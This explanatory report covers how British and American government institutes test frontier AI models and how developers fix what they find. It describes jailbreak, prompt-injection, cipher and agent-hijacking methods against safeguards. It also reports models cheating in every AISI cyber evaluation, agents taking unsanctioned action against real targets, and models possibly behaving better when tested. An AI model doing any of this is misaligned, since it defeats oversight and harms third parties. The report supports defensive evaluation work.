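# How government evaluators' findings reach AI developers, and what effect they have

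## Who tests AI models for governments, and on what terms

A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Since 2023, several governments have employed specialists to test these models, often before public release, and tell the developers what they find. A finding may be a weakness in a model's defences, a measurement of how well the model can carry out a cyberattack, or something the model did that nobody asked for. The developer then decides what to do about it. Most of these arrangements are voluntary and most of the reports are confidential, so what outsiders know comes largely from the governments and developers themselves.

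The best-documented government evaluators are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), neither of which can approve or ban a model.

### The British and American institutes

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced AISI in November 2023 at a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. According to The New York Times, the idea came from a meeting in Downing Street earlier that year, where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Sunak that AI's abilities were accelerating. Originally called the AI Safety Institute, it became the AI Security Institute in 2025. In *Our 2025 year in review*, its director, Beaumont (2025), presented the new name as a sign of a narrower remit. The institute works mainly on cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of human behaviour, and it also studies whether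 models act against their users' intentions. It has roughly 100 employees, who come from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Pay below the senior ranks is capped at £145,000 a year, and many employees gave up far larger pay packages in industry to join.

Published figures for AISI's funding differ, probably because they cover different periods. The New York Times put the government's total backing at £360 million. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, gave £240 million for the 2025 settlement and about £66 million for the annual budget. In October 2026 the British government added £120 million for testing and technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

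The American body was also founded in 2023, as the US AI Safety Institute. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the change to CAISI on 3 June 2025, and MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* quoted his complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The centre's mandate shifted at the same time towards national-security risks and foreign AI. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). White House officials had halted its public reports by then.

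Testing is only part of the centre's job. Its official NIST web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists tasks that include voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. The centre also has to assess foreign models, such as GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, and guard American technology against burdensome regulation abroad. This small office therefore defends the overseas interests of the same American companies whose models it checks for dangers.

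CAISI is small. Congress gave it $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. IFP, a US think tank that argues for a bigger CAISI, also counts a government loan and puts the year's total at about $15 million. Press comparisons with Britain disagree, probably because they use different figures for CAISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) puts AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's, while ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts CAISI's at about one-eighth of AISI's. A British budget of £66 million is roughly $88 million, which is nearly six times $15 million and almost nine times $10 million. Transformer also reports that AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff, which would mean CAISI has about thirty people.

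IFP estimates that CAISI would need at least $84 million a year to do everything that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 assigns to it. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored a bill to write the centre into law, told a House hearing in July 2026 that it needed closer to $100 million. His bill, still pending at the time, would have provided $20 million.

### Testing without legal power

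AISI cannot compel a company to share a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI relies on developers' goodwill. CAISI, in the United States, is in no stronger a position. Transformer observes that nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to heed its findings. Other parts of a government may have powers over a model's release, and an evaluator's results may influence how officials use those powers, but the evaluator itself can only report.

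Companies cooperate partly because they get skilled attackers to test their products. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, a post of September 2025, says the collaboration is meant to inform governments about AI's risks and to help developers make their systems more secure. Some evidence from outside AISI suggests that companies value this. When White House officials curbed CAISI's public work in June 2026, OpenAI was among the companies that had talked to the administration about preserving the centre's power, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The companies may also have wanted to avoid delays. Analysts in the same report thought that security officials might slow releases down, and a company could well prefer a civilian tester with no power to do that.

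British legislators have begun to see the arrangement as too weak. In November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in the country's safeguards. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee proposes that a separate regulator, rather than AISI, have the power to delay or prohibit a release, while AISI continues to supply technical evidence. This is a recommendation to ministers, and AISI's work still depends on developers' consent.

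Other countries have followed the British example. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar institutes in ten of them, and The New York Times lists Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore. Several of the institutes compare methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, differs because EU law gives it powers over developers.

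### From Bletchley to standing agreements

Government testing of AI models began at the Bletchley summit, where a group of governments and leading AI companies agreed that governments should take part in testing new models before and after release. The agreement had no legal force and did not specify what a company would have to hand over, or how early.

AISI started first, announcing in its February 2024 progress report that it had begun pre-deployment testing (testing a model before its public release). In April, the British and American institutes agreed to test models jointly, share access to them and exchange staff. In August, the US institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after their release. According to AISI's index of posts, the first joint tests were published on 19 November 2024, for an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude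 3.5 Sonnet, and on 18 December, for OpenAI's o1.

Over the next year, the relationship with OpenAI and Anthropic grew from single tests into continuing work on their defences. In September 2025 each company published an account of it, and NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) credited the joint American and British research with "concrete security improvements" at both. For evidence, the NIST notice referred readers to the companies' own posts. AISI reported that it had tested more than 30 models by December 2025.

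Agreements with other developers came later and vary in what they cover. Beaumont's review lists a research partnership with Google DeepMind, with shared data and joint publications, and commitments to work with AISI in the British government's broader agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, a Canadian developer. In February 2026, AISI announced a partnership with the company ElevenLabs on voice systems. Its 5 May 2026 agreement with Microsoft covers tests of high-risk capabilities and safeguards, and research on how society can withstand AI's effects. For the United States, Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026) lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI as the companies that CAISI works with. A signed agreement alone is little guide to how much an evaluator gets to see, which varies a good deal with the kind of test.

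### What a model can do

A capability test measures what a model can do when testers try hard to get its best performance. To test cyberattack skills, AISI builds simulated computer networks and has the model attack them. One simulation, of an attack on a corporate network, has 32 steps and would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. In spring 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had become the second model to complete one of its multi-step simulations.

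A model's score depends heavily on how hard the evaluator tries, so a low score may just mean the test was weak. AISI found that when it let AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves, step by step) use more computing power, their measured capability changed, and so did the apparent speed of progress at the frontier. Raw scores can also mislead when a model guesses its way to an answer by brute force, or fails only because the question was faulty. IFP notes that evaluators have to read long records of the model's reasoning to find out whether this happened.

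Refusals can also hide what a model is able to do. A model that declines to help with a cyberattack scores zero even if it knows how, but a user who later gets past the refusal could use its full ability. Evaluators may therefore ask for a helpful-only model, a version the developer would never sell, with refusal training or other guardrails removed for testing. To test capabilities, evaluators thus need the developer to provide early access, a generous allowance of computing power and, ideally, a helpful-only model.

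### How hard the safeguards are to get past

A safeguard is a measure that stops a model from giving harmful help. The developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and can ban the accounts of people who keep making them. It can also add a classifier, a separate model that checks users' prompts or the main model's answers and flags or blocks prohibited content. Large developers combine several safeguards, so a request that gets past one may still be stopped by another.

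Evaluators test safeguards by red-teaming, which means acting as attackers with the owner's permission. They look for jailbreaks, which are techniques that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of prohibited requests. Someone trying to make a weapon would need help with many different problems, and a universal jailbreak could provide it, while a technique that extracts one forbidden answer would be of limited use.

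AISI has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested, so the result of a safeguard test is better understood as a measure of the time and skill needed to get past the safeguards than as a pass or a fail. Comparing results also shows whether those amounts rise from one model to the next. AISI's red team told The New York Times that it needed about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. That figure is a rough guide to what a criminal would need, because AISI's attackers are specialists, and in the work it described in September 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI had given them tools and details of the safeguards that the public does not have. For a safeguard test, developers mainly need to provide this kind of help and a model with the same defences as the version customers will use.

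### What a model does unasked

In behaviour tests, evaluators look for things a model does without being told to. They give the model an ordinary task in a simulated setting, leave it some opportunity to overstep, and count how often it does so over many runs. AISI has used such tests to see whether models would sabotage AI safety research. In July 2026 it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In September it reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks through software or suppliers the target depends on) more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

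A model might recognise a test and behave better because of it. AISI studies this problem, but a clean result will always be open to doubt. Evaluators can reduce that doubt by making the simulation resemble real work, which requires knowing how the developer uses the model and what tools it has. They also benefit from seeing a model early. AISI examined an unfinished version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 before its release in November 2025. More recently, it has attacked the systems companies use to monitor AI agents on their own premises, which requires a developer to give access to part of its internal operations as well as a product.

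A developer's options also depend on what was tested. If a model can run a cyberattack, the sensible response is usually to strengthen its safeguards or limit who may use it. A hole in a safeguard is closer to an ordinary software fault, because engineers can close it and the evaluator can try the same attack again. Unwanted behaviour may call for new training or closer supervision, but success is harder to confirm because the model may only have become better at detecting the test.

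### How the public hears of a finding, and how the loop runs

Outsiders learn much of what they know about individual findings from system cards, in which developers describe a model's tests and safeguards at release. Transformer noted that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for its Mythos and Fable models listed several vulnerabilities that AISI had found but none that CAISI had found. This may be because AISI is larger and, in Transformer's view, better at this work. But developers choose what goes into their cards, so CAISI may have found vulnerabilities that the cards left out.

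The steps form a feedback loop. The developer gives the evaluator access to a model, its safeguards or both. The evaluator runs its tests and reports the findings, usually in confidence. Staff at the developer check each finding, judge how serious it is and decide what to deal with first. "They try to fix it, report something back to us," Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, told The New York Times. The evaluator can then retest the fix against the original attack and variations on it. Finally, the developer uses its safety framework, a written policy on which capabilities require which safeguards, to decide whether to release the model and under what restrictions. A voluntary agreement does not require the developer to complete the fixes and retests before release, so a model can go on sale with findings unresolved, and testing can continue afterwards.

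## What evaluators need to see and what a useful report contains

Evaluators can report only what they can find with the access they have. Someone using a public chatbot may discover that it answers a dangerous question, but will rarely learn which safeguard should have stopped the answer. The engineers who receive the report then have to work that out before they can fix the problem.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of what they had shown to government testers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes AISI's attacks on the company's safeguards against biological misuse, and separate work with CAISI on the security of a product. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes attacks by both CAISI and AISI on the "constitutional classifiers" that guard Claude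 models against jailbreaks. The details come from the companies, and AISI has confirmed only in general terms that it had such access.

### Levels of access

The public product is the easiest thing to test, since anyone can open an account, and testing it shows most directly what a criminal could do today. Some faults arise from how a product's parts fit together, so testers can find them only by using the whole product. When AISI tested OpenAI's system from end to end, it found configuration faults that let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation. CAISI found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. It first judged them useless to an attacker because other protections blocked their use, but when it combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent, the attack worked about half the time.

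The public product is much less suitable for measuring what the underlying model can do. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that refusals and limits on the number of requests both get in the way, and that the limits can leave testers with too few results for reliable statistics. The model is also already on sale, so other people may discover a dangerous ability before the evaluators do.

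Evaluators who get an early version of a model can report problems before the model reaches customers. CAISI saw ChatGPT Agent early and later attacked the released version. OpenAI says the early access helped the team understand how the system worked. Developers can also share checkpoints, which are copies of a model from different points in its training and could show when a dangerous ability first appeared. But models keep changing, so an evaluator may describe a version that differs a good deal from the one customers get.

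Helpful-only models are mainly a tool for measuring capability. ETV Bharat's *UK AI Safety Body Finds OpenAI, Anthropic Agents Breached Security Rules* (2026) explains that AISI similarly turns off a model's cyber classifiers to measure its maximum capability. Helpful-only models are also useful for testing safeguards. Suppose an attack gets a safeguarded model to answer a prohibited question, but the answer is vague. The tester can put the same question directly to the helpful-only version. If that answer is also vague, the model probably lacks the knowledge; if it is good, the attack bypassed the safeguards but made the answer worse. Anthropic reports that its helpful-only versions allowed more precise scoring of harmful outputs. It also supplied versions with intermediate levels of protection, so that testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to increasingly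 strong defences.

A prototype safeguard is one that the developer has built but not yet deployed. Evaluators who attack a prototype can expose design mistakes while the design is still fairly easy to change. OpenAI gave AISI non-public prototypes, and Anthropic gave both institutes several early versions of its classifiers. The testers found that these early versions were vulnerable to prompt injection, a class of attack in which hidden instructions make a model behave in ways its designer did not intend.

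Users see only whether a system answered or refused, but that result usually depends on a classifier score, which estimates how likely the text is to be prohibited. The system blocks text that scores above a threshold. Anthropic let government testers see these scores, which helped them refine their attacks. Scores can also show that a classifier is blocking a whole category of dangerous requests by only a small margin, which gives the developer reason to strengthen it even though nobody has gotten past it yet.

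OpenAI also uses monitors, which are models that look for misuse and write out their reasoning. AISI could read that reasoning, and OpenAI describes this access as a way to find vulnerabilities more efficiently. When a monitor lets a harmful request through, its reasoning may show whether it misunderstood the request or understood it but wrongly judged it permissible. Developers might fix a misunderstanding with more training and a wrong judgement with clearer instructions. Testers should treat this evidence with some caution, because a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer.

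An evaluator needs the developer's internal policy to know whether an answer counts as a failure. Students and weapon-makers may ask some of the same questions about biology, and a short public usage rule will not specify which questions a model should answer. OpenAI shared its internal guidance on biological misuse. Anthropic shared lists of specific prohibited requests, the criteria for judging answers, the design of its safeguards, and the vulnerabilities it already knew about. An evaluator who has the policy can distinguish a safeguard that fails to enforce the rules from a rule that permits something dangerous.

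Finally, evaluators need to be able to switch off one safeguard at a time, because a strong safeguard can hide a weakness in another while both are running. OpenAI let AISI disable selected protections to test the remaining parts separately. OpenAI also turned off the system that bans accounts, because otherwise the testers would presumably have been locked out much of the time.

### How deep this access goes

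Security specialists divide access into black-box, grey-box and white-box, depending on how much of a system's interior the tester can see. By this measure, the two companies' lists offer less access than they seem to. Charnock and colleagues class helpful-only models, visible reasoning and the option to disable classifiers as black-box access, because the tester still only sends requests and reads the output. In their scheme, grey-box access includes classifier scores, the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, and the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further) on the evaluator's own data. Neither company's list includes white-box access, which exposes the model's internal calculations and can reveal dangerous abilities that ordinary questioning misses.

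Charnock and colleagues also grade information and time, and combine the three into "access levels". AL1, with black-box access and minimal information, might suit a minor update to an existing model. AL2 adds grey-box access and substantial information about, for example, training data, the company's own test results and the design of its safeguards, and they suggest it for a significant jump in capability. AL3, with white-box access and comprehensive information, is for the biggest advances or for cases where the decision to release depends on the evaluation. The collaborations of 2025 seem to have reached roughly AL2 for safeguards, though neither company described sharing details of its training data.

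A common vocabulary for describing access would help outsiders understand what government testing involved. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, observe that developers usually grant non-public access through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Two system cards may therefore both mention government testing even though one evaluator had access to the safeguards for months and the other had a chat window for a few days. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, held workshops in late 2025 with evaluators, security specialists and people from frontier developers. The resulting paper, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, also recommends shared tiers of access. Embedded assessments are more ambitious still, and GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposed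 terms for them in September 2026.

### The costs of deep access

Developers have sound reasons to hesitate to share sensitive information with evaluators. A leaked list of a classifier's blind spots would help attackers, and Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators who work with several companies could unintentionally pass know-how between them. Setting up secure access also takes time from staff who may be busy preparing a launch. The 2026 proposals include safeguards borrowed from other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically, records of who opened which file, and rooms where evaluators can read documents but not remove them. RUSI favours the principle of least privilege, giving each person only the access the task requires. It also recommends that developers not let security concerns impede safety-critical tests.

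Deep access also makes the results less representative of what real attackers could do. OpenAI stresses that real attackers would not have the monitor's reasoning or the safeguard designs, and would face account bans that AISI did not. It thinks some of the failures AISI found would be much harder for a malicious user to reach. This is a fair point, although OpenAI has an interest in making it. Still, deep access lets a small team find in weeks what might take outsiders far longer, and criminals may have more time than the team does.

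A useful report states whether privileged access was needed only to find an attack or is also needed to use it. A tester may need classifier scores to discover a weakness that anyone could then exploit from an ordinary account. Other attacks work only when a safeguard is switched off, which it never is for customers. The evaluator can usually tell which kind an attack is by repeating the finished attack without any special access. If the report omits this check, the developer has to guess.

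Test conditions can also change what a result means. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cyber evaluations, AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. According to ETV Bharat, AISI disclosed that it had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled the cyber classifiers, and that faulty prompts in some runs had made the task harder and pushed the model towards more transgressive methods. A reader who saw only the figure of 10 in 122 could easily mistake it for the rate in ordinary customer use.

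### What makes a finding usable

AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, sets out five steps, mainly for developers testing their own safeguards. The developer states what its safeguards must achieve, lists the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular retests, and decides whether all this is enough. Government evaluators' findings are part of the evidence gathered in the third step, but their value depends heavily on the first. AISI suggests turning a usage rule, such as one that forbids users to carry out cyberattacks with the model, into a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from doing so. A test can show that such a requirement has not been met. AISI also wants the developer to specify which attackers it is considering and what it assumes about them, because a safeguard that stops a curious teenager may not stop a team of specialists.

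Outside researchers have reported flaws to software companies for decades. By convention, they tell the company privately and delay publication until it has had time to fix the flaw. The report normally includes the affected version, the steps that trigger the flaw and the likely consequences. In September 2025, AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published *From bugs to bypasses*, a post on how far such practices can help with AI safeguards. Many of them carry over, with some changes.

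AI failures are harder to reproduce than many software flaws, which appear every time someone follows the same steps. A language model's output is partly random, so the same attack may succeed once and fail the next time, even when nothing has changed. A single success shows that an attack can work, but to show how often it works, the evaluator has to repeat it and report the number of successes and attempts. CAISI reported that its attack on ChatGPT Agent succeeded about 50 per cent of the time, which gave OpenAI a baseline for measuring a fix.

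Repeating a test is useful only if the developer can recreate its setting. The report should therefore identify the version of the model and of each safeguard, the tools available to the model, any protections the tester had switched off, and any non-public information the tester used. Developers often change these things without changing the product's name. Brundage and colleagues propose that findings state their assumptions and the conditions under which they are valid, and that they lapse when those no longer hold. Changes outside the company can also invalidate a finding. AISI notes that when third parties discover new ways around safeguards, users may be able to draw new capabilities out of a model.

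Naming the component that failed gets the report to the right people, since an engineer who trains classifiers can do little about a fault in account enforcement. AISI's principles distinguish system safeguards, which stop users from getting harmful behaviour out of the model, from access safeguards, which keep dangerous users out, and maintenance safeguards, which keep both effective over time. At OpenAI, AISI's reports led to different kinds of work, including changes to the product, changes to policy enforcement, and further training for classifiers.

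Rating severity is the weakest part of current practice. Software security has a common scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates flaws from 0 to 10, but AI safeguards have no equally settled scale. A GovAI technical report, *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, observes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective or how they compare between models. Until there is, a success rate means little on its own, and the evaluator has to supply a baseline, such as the rate at which the model answers the same questions when asked plainly, or the rate for the previous version.

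Another useful measure is the effort an attack takes to develop. OpenAI and AISI counted moderation flags, the warnings that a tester's activity triggered during development. Towards the end of their work in 2025, AISI's testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak against the full system, and they triggered many flags along the way. OpenAI concluded that it would probably notice a malicious user who tried the same thing, through its monitoring, and eventually ban the account. This is less reassuring about someone who obtains a finished attack from somebody else than about someone who develops one alone on the platform, since the flags came largely from the development.

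A report is also more useful if it states what class of weakness the finding belongs to. Software engineers have a public catalogue of such classes, the Common Weakness Enumeration. AI has nothing with the same standing, though Anthropic's account groups its findings in a similar way, with prompt injection in one group and ciphers and other kinds of disguise in others. A developer that knows only the exact wording of a successful attack may block that wording but leave similar attacks working. Anthropic restructured its safeguards in response to one universal jailbreak because it recognised that the problem went beyond that example.

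Finally, the finding has to arrive while the developer can still act on it. A flaw found in a prototype may take a few days to fix, but finding the same flaw two days before launch puts the engineers under pressure to explain it away. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) suggests that developers need findings earlier than before, because risks now emerge during development itself. A report on those risks could come late even if it arrives several weeks before release.

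### An invented example

The following finding, with all its figures, is invented. A government evaluator has tested an unreleased model that has two classifiers, one for users' requests and one for the model's answers. Its first draft is short:

> We got the model to answer dangerous biology questions by disguising them. The safeguards appear weak and should be improved before release.

This may well be true, and it is almost useless to the developer, whose engineers do not know which version failed, how often, or whether the same questions would have worked without a disguise. The second draft describes the same discovery:

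> Disguised requests, a type of obfuscated input, get past the input classifier in release candidate 3. This breaches your requirement that customers cannot get answers to your list of prohibited biology questions. We tested the safeguards you plan to launch with, but with account bans off and classifier scores visible to us. We asked 50 questions from your list four times each in plain words and four times each in disguise, which gave 200 trials of each kind. Graders who did not know which kind they were reading decided whether each answer gave real help. With every safeguard except account bans on, 2 plain requests and 124 disguised requests produced harmful answers, and the disguise worked at least once for 41 of the 50 questions. With the other safeguards off, the input classifier stopped 188 plain requests and 7 disguised ones, while the output classifier stopped 190 answers to plain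 requests and 64 to disguised ones. We then repeated the attack from an ordinary customer account, with bans on and no access to scores, and got harmful answers to 1 of 200 plain requests and 119 of 200 disguised ones. One specialist took nine days to develop the disguise and raised 640 moderation flags, but the finished version raised three flags in 200 trials. We attach the requests, answers and settings. Your launch is five weeks away, and we can retest within two days of a change.

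The plain requests are the control condition. They succeeded in 1 per cent of trials, compared with 62 per cent for the disguised requests, so the disguise caused the difference and the safeguards are not weak in general. Engineers can use the classifier results to decide where to start. The input classifier stops almost every plain request but almost no disguised ones, while the output classifier still catches about a third of the disguised attempts. Because the attack works nearly as well from an ordinary account, the developer cannot dismiss it as a result of special access.

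If the developer bans an account after 20 flags, anyone inventing the disguise from scratch would lose about 32 accounts, while someone who copied the finished version would raise three flags and keep the account. Good monitoring therefore lowers the urgency only while the method stays secret, which is also a reason to restrict who can read the attachments.

### Meetings, written reports and the report before launch

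Anthropic says it kept daily channels open with the institutes during critical phases and held frequent technical discussions. OpenAI and AISI met about once a week from May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August. More recently, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee chair that the institute was "in daily conversation with industry partners", including Anthropic. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quoted his letter in September 2026, in a story about models that AISI had not received for testing, so frequent conversation does not guarantee access. It is also unclear from the quoted phrase how much of the conversation concerns specific findings.

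Frequent meetings suit work that neither side fully understands yet. An engineer can ask what a tester saw, or explain that a surprising result comes from a test setting. OpenAI built special configurations in response to AISI's early results, which let the institute test more closely whatever had looked suspicious. This would have been difficult with a single report at the end. But people remember meetings differently, and a month after someone mentions a problem on a call, there may be nobody responsible for it.

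A written vulnerability report states the evaluator's claim and the conditions under which it holds, gives the developer something to assign to a team, and lets the evaluator check later whether the problem has gone. During the same months, AISI produced more than a dozen detailed reports, roughly one a week, and OpenAI sorted them by priority. A report takes longer to prepare than a phone call, so for a serious flaw it makes sense to call first and write afterwards. CAISI reported its attacks on ChatGPT Agent immediately.

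Brundage and colleagues propose a standard structure for final reports, covering the scope of the work, the degree of confidence, the conclusions, the reasoning and any recommendations. They would also let the company correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. That safeguard seems especially useful when testers and engineers have talked every day for months and may have come to share assumptions.

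A single report just before launch is most convenient for the developer. It takes little staff time, fits the release schedule, and lets the evaluator examine something close to the final product. But it usually comes from a short test. According to Charnock and colleagues, AISI and Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues argue that with three weeks or less, evaluators can usually find only the obvious vulnerabilities, because they lack time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. A report that finds no problems after a week is therefore weak evidence of safety. If it does find problems, the company has little time to respond before launch.

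Anthropic believes that single evaluations are valuable but that sustained work uncovers more complex vulnerabilities, because the testers come to know the system well. The types of finding it describes make this plausible, although nobody has published a comparison of the two approaches on the same model. An evaluator that has worked with a company for a long time can still write a report before launch. The company's decision-makers may need one, since they are unlikely to have attended the weekly meetings.

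## How developers fix safeguards and have them retested

After reproducing a reported attack, a developer's staff have to find the component at fault and change it, preferably without making the product worse for ordinary customers. Developers have described three cases from 2025 in some detail and several later ones more briefly, mostly in system cards.

### Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent

CAISI found two conventional software vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 and at first judged them useless. In certain circumstances, they would have let a skilled attacker remotely control the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and impersonate the user on other sites where the user was logged in. CAISI combined them with a hijack that got past several AI-based protections. OpenAI says it fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day.

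OpenAI did not describe the fix. An attack that needs several steps fails if any one of them fails, so engineers could have stopped this one by correcting only the two conventional flaws. That is familiar work, which would explain the speed of the fix, but it would have left the agent about as easy to hijack as before. Hijacking remained a problem. That December, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) reported that the company was using an automated attacker to find exploits against its browser agent, so that engineers could patch them before criminals used them.

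Private researchers can get quick fixes too. SecurityWeek reports that the security firm Zenity disclosed another flaw involving OpenAI's agents on 4 June 2026 and that OpenAI fixed it on 8 June. CAISI's official status may therefore have had little to do with the speed of the earlier fix. CAISI contributed mainly by continuing to work on two flaws that looked useless, with a team that understood both conventional hacking and AI. The team also used ChatGPT Agent to help with the search.

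Accounts differ on who first dismissed the flaws. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* says OpenAI's engineers did, while OpenAI says CAISI did. CyberScoop was summarising OpenAI's post and probably misread it. The difference matters a little, because a company that wrongly dismissed a reported flaw would have a problem with how it sorts reports by urgency. In OpenAI's version, the testers corrected their own first judgement.

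### Deciding what to fix first

Large developers receive reports from government evaluators, private testing firms, academics and members of the public, and cannot treat them all as emergencies. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for sorting reports of cyber jailbreaks, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores each jailbreak on four questions:

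- How far does it take an attacker beyond the tools already available?
- How many different kinds of attack does it help with?
- How little effort does it take to turn the jailbreak into a working attack?
- How easily could a criminal get hold of the technique?

The sum gives a level from CJS-0 to CJS-4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Staff may raise the level but not lower it. They may raise it, for example, when the jailbreak combines with other unresolved findings into something materially worse. Findings combined in roughly this way with ChatGPT Agent.

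If a jailbreak scores zero on the first question, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is classed as informational. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else had would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. This seems like the right way to measure the extra harm one jailbreak can do, but it also makes a weakness less urgent as soon as competitors' models have it too. If every developer reasons this way, a weakness they all share might never become urgent for any of them.

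Factors other than severity also affect what gets fixed. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model with strong cyber capabilities and heavy safeguards, on 9 June 2026. Amazon researchers then bypassed the safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that much weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could produce the same exploit demonstration. The bypass would presumably rank near the bottom of the draft scale. But the researchers' report had led the US government to impose export controls, and Anthropic had taken the model offline in response. The company trained a new classifier within about two weeks.

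Anthropic has since promised to begin deploying preliminary defences against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity, and was setting up a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. OpenAI also has a rapid response team. These arrangements are sensible, but each company judges how serious the weaknesses in its own product are.

### Three kinds of repair at OpenAI

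From May to August 2025, AISI tested OpenAI's biological safeguards in many rounds. AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked again. OpenAI sorts its responses to AISI's reports into three kinds.

Engineers had to change the product's configuration to fix the faults that let harmful material bypass moderation. A better classifier would not have helped, because a classifier cannot block text that never reaches it. Configuration fixes are the easiest to check, since a message either passes through moderation or it does not.

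Other reports led to fixes in how OpenAI enforced its policy. OpenAI gives no example, but a monitor might correctly identify a prohibited answer while the software around it fails to block the answer or count it against the user's account. Engineers would then need to fix that software, even if the policy and the monitor were sound.

The third remedy was to train the classifiers further. Engineers usually do this by collecting examples of the attack, adding harmless requests that resemble it, and training the classifier to distinguish the two. The retrained classifier will catch more of the attacks but seldom all of them, and the training may change how it classifies unrelated requests.

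That last risk is one reason to keep old attacks. Software engineers often write a test for a fault they have fixed, called a regression test, and rerun it after every later change in case the fault returns. OpenAI did something similar with a set of universal jailbreaks that AISI had found against its monitors, partly by hand and partly with automated methods. OpenAI used the set both to improve the monitors and to measure them. Using the same set for both can overstate how well the monitors work, because a classifier may learn to recognise the particular attacks it was trained on and still miss similar ones. The usual precaution is to keep some attacks out of the training and measure only on those. It is unclear from OpenAI's account whether it did this.

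It is also hard to say how much of the improvement was due to AISI, because OpenAI used other outside testers in the same period. OpenAI counted more than 5,000 hours of testing across three campaigns. One of the outside testers, FAR.AI, found only three partial vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent in 40 hours, but VentureBeat reports that FAR.AI criticised the product's heavy reliance on monitoring as a potential single point of failure. Patching individual attacks would not address that criticism, which concerns the product's design.

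### Patching and redesign at Anthropic

Anthropic patched the prompt injection weaknesses that CAISI and AISI found in its constitutional classifiers. After the testers attacked with ciphers and substituted characters, it improved its detection systems to recognise disguised content whatever the encoding. It also made targeted changes to the filters to counter attacks that scattered a harmful request among innocent text. The testers had built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one, and in September 2025 Anthropic was still using the result to improve its safeguards.

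Anthropic has not described in detail how it restructured its safeguards after the universal jailbreak that encoded harmful exchanges, but its later post *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* shows what removing a class of weakness can involve.

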